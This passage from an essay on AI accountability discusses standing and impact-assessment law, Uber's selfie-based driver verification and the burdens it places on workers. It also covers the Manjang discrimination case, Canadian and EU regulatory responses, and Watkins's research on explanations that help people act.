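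Many complaints fail even earlier, for lack of standing, the right to have a federal court hear a case. A plaintiff has to show an injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a remedy the court could provide. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required the injury to be "concrete and particularized" and "actual or imminent". That requirement is hard to meet when the injury is a slightly higher chance of rejection spread over a million applicants.

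Environmental law offers a way around part of this problem. Opponents of a pipeline usually sue the agency that accepted the assessment, not the company that wants to build the pipeline. They can argue that the assessment ignored or badly measured an important effect, or that the agency should have chosen a less harmful alternative. They don't have to prove that the pipeline has already hurt anyone. Metcalf and colleagues hope that an AIA law could create similar procedural rights for people affected by algorithms.

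Such a law would ease the standing requirement without removing it. In *Lujan* the Court used the example of someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam. That person can object to a missing assessment without proving that one would have stopped the dam, but someone at the other end of the country can't. It is not obvious who has a close enough connection to a hiring algorithm to sue. A current applicant might qualify, but someone who might apply next year probably would not.

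The authors' practical proposals are more modest. The public should be able to read what a system is for, its limits and how its developer measured fairness, and researchers should have access to the assessments. Regulators should also work with the standards bodies where advocates can influence how developers measure things. The authors admit that people may not organise at all when a harm is scattered and falls mostly on those with the least power.

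### A weaker environmental model

Metcalf and colleagues' best evidence that lawsuits improve assessments comes from environmental justice. Communities that already lived with heavy pollution sued over projects that would add to it. Lawsuits and public pressure led to a 1994 presidential order, and agencies began to consider who would bear the damage. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

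Two further changes that year weakened the model. The White House Council on Environmental Quality repealed the rules that had told federal agencies how to conduct environmental assessments. The underlying statute remains, but each agency now follows its own procedures. Then in May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the agency for not fully examining the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight participating justices sided with the agency. The majority told courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of an assessment, and held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects.

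The ruling covers only environmental assessments, but the same reasoning would be damaging in an AI law. Much of the harm from software happens after someone other than its developer starts using it, as when landlords began using credit scores. If a regulator could treat each later use as a separate project, it could approve an assessment that left out all of them, and a court that deferred to the regulator would be unlikely to object. A legislature that wants the public to be able to challenge such an omission would have to state in the law that assessments must cover later uses, because it can no longer count on judges to infer that requirement.

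## The work people do to make AI systems function

Descriptions of software, including those in impact assessments, tend to leave out the people who keep it working. Watkins's fieldwork is about those people. Its common theme is that an AI system often produces a usable judgement only because someone on the spot has done unpaid and unnoticed work.

Elish and Watkins describe an early example of this work in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), their study of Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital that predicted which emergency patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software produced a risk score, but nurses had to make sure it led to treatment. They monitored the alerts and phoned the doctors, who were not used to nurses calling them with a computer's prediction. The nurses worked out for themselves when to call and what to say. Elish and Watkins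 call this repair work because the nurses were mending hospital routines that the tool had disrupted. The nurses were salaried, but ride-hail drivers do similar work in their own time and lose income when it fails.

### One face or many

Drivers for Uber and some other platforms must pass a face check before they can work. Watkins calls this facial verification, in which software compares one face with the photo already attached to an account (one-to-one), as an iPhone does when its owner unlocks it. Facial recognition compares a face with many stored ones (one-to-many), usually using footage of people who don't know about it. People use the two terms loosely, and Watkins's own first paper on drivers has "facial recognition" in its subtitle.

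The distinction matters because the usual objection to facial recognition is that it allows covert surveillance. *Stop Blaming Facial Recognition for Workplace Surveillance* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that American factories and warehouses mostly use the technology for "one mundane job", confirming who a worker is at time clocks and secured doors. ITIF adds that rules aimed at a device easily miss their target because the same device can support very different uses of data.

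Drivers may have to take a facial verification check alone in a car at night, whereas a factory time clock is indoors, usually in steady light and with a supervisor nearby. Much of what drivers told Watkins was about the software failing to recognise them.

### How Uber's check works

Uber brought Real-Time ID Check to cities across the United States in September 2016. Sullivan (2016) presented it in *Selfies and Security* as a way to protect passengers by confirming that the right person was driving, and to protect drivers by keeping fraudsters from using their accounts.

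In *Engineering Safety with Uber's Real-Time ID Check*, published in March 2017, Sachdeva, Kovalev and Bajaj explained how the check works. The app selects drivers at random and asks them for a selfie. If the phone's GPS shows that the car is moving, the app tells the driver to pull over first. Microsoft's software then looks for a face in the picture, and if it finds none, the driver has to try again. If it finds one, it extracts features such as eye position and face shape, compares them with those in the stored photo, and returns a confidence score for whether both pictures show the same person. If the pictures match, the driver can start work; otherwise, Uber blocks the account while it investigates.

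Someone has to decide how high a score a driver needs to pass. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also locks out more genuine drivers whose pictures came out badly. Uber's engineers compared several vendors on this trade-off and chose Microsoft because its software accepted the largest share of genuine matches. They did not publish the threshold or the error rates.

Uber's engineers described a problem that Watkins would later hear about from drivers. The app's dark screen produced useless selfies in places like a parking lot at night, so the engineers made the screen white and turned up its brightness. They also moved face detection from the phone to Uber's servers, because many drivers had cheap Android phones that could not run it.

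### What drivers do to be recognised

Watkins interviewed drivers and analysed an online drivers' community. She reported this work in *Took a Pic and Got Declined, Vexed and Perplexed*, a paper for the 2020 CSCW conference on computing and cooperative work. She returned to the subject in *Face Work* (2023).

Some drivers had to photograph themselves repeatedly before the system accepted them. Others could not log in, and had to visit a customer service centre and wait hours or days for a person to correct the mistake. Some got out of their cars in dark parking lots and crouched in front of the headlights so that the camera could see them. Drivers also worried about how long the company kept their pictures and who else received them. In a talk at Princeton, Watkins also named high-speed traffic as a danger, and argued that a system sold as a safety measure had created new threats to workers'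 lives and livelihoods.

The 2020 paper concludes that responsibility for making Uber's identity check work falls on drivers. Uber wants to know who is driving, but the driver has to find enough light, hold the phone and bear the loss if the match fails. As Watkins later put it, "workers are the ones who have to create and maintain the conditions" for the system to reach a judgement.

This work also hides the failures that make it necessary. Sullivan reported that more than 99% of drivers in the pilot were "ultimately verified" and that unclear profile photos caused most mismatches. A driver who passed on the fourth attempt, under a streetlight, would count among the 99%. The figure is decent evidence that few drivers stayed blocked for good, but it doesn't measure what the others did to get verified. In the vocabulary of the 2021 works, it measures impact but misses the harm to drivers who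 struggled to verify themselves in a parking lot.

Interviews are well suited to finding such harms. An accuracy test on well-lit photographs would not have revealed a driver crouching by a bumper. But interviews can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many checks went smoothly for each problem reported, and drivers with no complaints have less reason to post online. Interviews also can't establish whether the check fails more often for people with dark skin. That would require Uber's own logs and a way to tell which rejected drivers were genuine.

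### A survey of drivers in India

The closest thing to a count comes from India, which has about 600,000 Uber drivers. Pulitzer Center's *Uber's Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022) describes an MIT Technology Review survey of 150 of them. Almost half said a problem with a selfie had locked them out of their accounts, temporarily or permanently. Many blamed a haircut or a beard, and others blamed the lighting. Adnan Taqi, a driver in Mumbai, was locked out for 48 hours after taking a selfie around dusk. Days later, another selfie locked him out for a week.

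The journalist Varsha Bansal described her method in the Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Impact of Facial Recognition on Uber Drivers* (2023). She had wanted a random sample, but messages to union chat groups brought almost no replies, and Uber representatives stopped her from talking to drivers at Bangalore airport. She got roughly 250 responses through union leaders, journalism students and her own phone calls. She then removed 85 responses from drivers for a rival company, along with duplicates and reports of lockouts unrelated to facial recognition.

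Drivers with a grievance were probably more willing to answer, so "half" is not a reliable estimate for the country. But the figure could also be too low, since drivers whom Uber had blocked for good would be harder to find among people still driving.

Even so, half is not as hard to reconcile with Uber's 99% as it looks. Drivers face the check repeatedly. Suppose it wrongly locks out a genuine driver once in every 200 checks. Someone who takes one check each working day would then have an even chance of at least one lockout after 138 checks, or about six months. (This assumes that failures strike at random. If they cluster on people with scratched cameras or night shifts, fewer drivers get locked out, but those drivers suffer it more often.)

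The Pulitzer Center article also describes an audit by the researchers Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain, who ran four commercial systems on photographs of 32,184 Indian election candidates. Microsoft's software failed to find any face in more than 1,000 of them, the worst result of the four. The audit doesn't give a failure rate for Uber because it didn't use selfies taken in cars, but it suggests that some drivers could fail before the software compares them with anyone.

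### Uber's case for the check

A driver who has passed Uber's screening can lend the account to somebody with no licence or insurance, and a passenger getting into a car at night may not notice. Uber made this argument in its reply to the campaign group Privacy International, which included the reply in *Pa's story*.

Uber also denies that software decides who loses an account. It told Privacy International that three human reviewers look at the photos after a failed check, and that it restricts access further only if a majority of them see a mismatch. In India, it said, at least two people check the photos, in under 25 seconds. In Britain and the EU, it said, drivers can choose to have people rather than software check their selfies.

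Human reviewers make mistakes too. Rob Jenkins, a psychologist at the University of York, told Canadian MPs that experienced passport officers have error rates of about 10%. If three reviewers each had that error rate and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong in about 3% of cases. But all three would be looking at the same dark photograph, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

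Uber accepts that facial verification has historically worked less well on darker skin, but says its internal tests found no evidence that its system flags dark-skinned people more often. Outsiders cannot check this. The benefits are also hard to judge, because neither of Uber's two early posts about the system gives the number of impostors it caught.

### The Manjang case

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a British courier who had delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019, nearly got these questions before a tribunal. Privacy International interviewed a man it calls "Pa", who is evidently Manjang, although the group describes him as a private hire driver. He said that the app asked for selfies up to three times a day and that he had to adjust the lights inside his car to get one accepted. One night he found that Uber had deactivated his account, alleging that he had let somebody else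 use it. He said that Uber refused his request for a person to look at the pictures.

In October 2021 Manjang brought claims of indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* reports that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded the case. Uber Eats tried to have the claim struck out, but a judge refused after a hearing in May 2022. Manjang applied to amend his claims three times as the company revealed more about its process, according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*. He also disputed that any human had taken part in his checks.

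The parties settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. BBC News reported in *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* that Manjang had his account back and was still working for Uber Eats. Rob Moss wrote in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (2024) that "ethnically-biased" technology had led to the suspension, but no tribunal made that finding. The settlement came about eight months before the final hearing, and the law firm BCLP pointed out in its *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) that the question of bias would therefore not be tested.

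The case is weak evidence about the software but better evidence about accountability. The tribunal was the kind of outside forum called for in the 2021 works. During the proceedings, Uber Eats disclosed things it had not told Manjang before. But getting that far for one courier took a regulator, a union and almost two and a half years, and the settlement ended the questioning before anyone had to answer in public.

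### Watkins before the Canadian Parliament

In 2022 Watkins gave evidence in a personal capacity to the House of Commons ethics committee, which was studying facial recognition. She told MPs that oversight of police use had grown while facial recognition checks on workers were under-regulated, and she called a moratorium "the only morally appropriate regulatory response."

Until a moratorium came, Watkins wanted regulators to make companies release the data behind their claims about fraud and carry out algorithmic impact assessments in consultation with marginalised groups. She also suggested that companies offer workers more than one way to prove who they are. This last proposal seems the most useful because it could help drivers immediately, before anyone has settled the error rate. But the alternative would have to be about as hard to cheat as the selfie check, or impostors would choose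 it.

Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) devotes a short section to the workplace, and it draws entirely on Watkins. It records her acknowledgement that some workers favour face checks. (A driver who fears that someone will hijack the account has an obvious reason to.)

None of the committee's 19 recommendations mentions workers, but two could have applied to them. One called for a moratorium on facial recognition by federal police and "Canadian industries", unless they consulted the Privacy Commissioner or had a judge's authorisation. The committee counted one-to-one systems as facial recognition, so read literally, the moratorium covered drivers' selfies. The other would have stopped companies from making "goods or services" conditional on biometric data. Whether this would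 help drivers depends on whether the app is a service to them or is in fact their employer, which platforms and unions have disputed for years. The recommendations on impact assessment applied only to government.

The Government of Canada acknowledged the call for a moratorium but did not agree to it. It preferred privacy law that applies to every technology and pointed to Bill C-27, then before Parliament. That bill would have barred companies from demanding more personal information than a service needs, but Uber could have argued that its service needs facial information. According to openparliament.ca, an MP was still raising the moratorium in the House in October 2024. Bill C-27 died three months later when the Prime Minister had Parliament prorogued.

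### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union wrote Watkins's distinction into law in its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to implement it. Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated systems to establish a worker's identity by comparing biometric data with the stored data of individuals in a database, which the preamble describes as one-to-many identification. A platform may still compare a worker's face with a picture the worker supplied earlier, if data protection law otherwise allows it.

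The ban therefore does not affect the selfie check. It probably stops a platform from searching all its drivers' photos to see whether one person holds several accounts. That improves privacy but does not help the driver in the parking lot.

Other articles help that driver more. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, and the platform must give written reasons and review the decision on request. If Uber still blocked accounts automatically after a mismatch, as its engineers described in 2017, that would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for a human decision. Platforms must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, seek workers' views for it and give the result to their representatives. Workers can take the assessment to a regulator, though they have no veto.

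### Explanations that help people act

A rejected driver usually learns only that the photo failed. In later research, Watkins examined what people would need to know about an AI system to do something about its mistakes. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Sunnie Kim, Watkins and colleagues studied 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. They asked the users what they wanted to know about the AI and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, including heatmaps showing which parts of a photo had influenced the answer.

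The users cared less about technical details than about information they could use. They wanted to know when to trust the app, how to get better at identifying birds themselves, and how to take photos the app could handle, which drivers had been working out by trial and error. A sample of twenty users can reveal such needs but is too small to show how common they are, and the study did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's results. The stakes were also very different from those for drivers, because a birdwatcher whose photo fails loses a sighting and can stop using the app.

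At Intel, Watkins applied the idea to people doing manual work in manufacturing. Data & Society's profile of her describes her research and governance work there on trust, transparency and explainability. *ACE, Action and Control via Explanations* (2025), which she wrote with colleagues, concerns assistants that use cameras, speech and documents to follow a person through a task. It proposes that a language model describe what the system has inferred the worker is doing, in a structured form people can read. The worker could then correct the description, and the system would learn from the correction.

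ACE is a proposal, and no trial has shown whether technicians would find the corrections worth making. It still requires people to do extra work for the machine. It makes that work visible, so an employer could count it and pay for it, but the design doesn't require employers to do so.

### Intel's council and the outside forum

Watkins was the first person Intel hired directly onto its Responsible AI Council. The council assesses projects throughout their life cycle for risks including misuse, bias, loss of privacy and limits on free expression. The council is still not an outside forum by the 2021 standard.

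Uber's experience shows the strengths and limits of an internal team. Its engineers noticed the problem with dark parking lots early and improved the screen, probably sooner than any regulator would have made them. Drivers still reported the same problem years later, and nobody outside the company could make it publish how many genuine drivers it was locking out.

Watkins has discussed internal governance on an expert panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review. She agreed that most companies' responsible-AI programmes were unprepared for generative AI, and her concerns included how labour for data labelling is sourced. She mildly disagreed that companies were investing enough in such programmes. She agreed that one central team should manage them, giving Intel's council as the example, and added that it helps to have "champions" in the business units.

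Those answers cover where review should sit inside a company, but not whether someone outside should be able to overrule it. Watkins comes closest to that question by welcoming the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, for taking a risk-based approach like Intel's. Only the AI Act gives an outside body power over a company.
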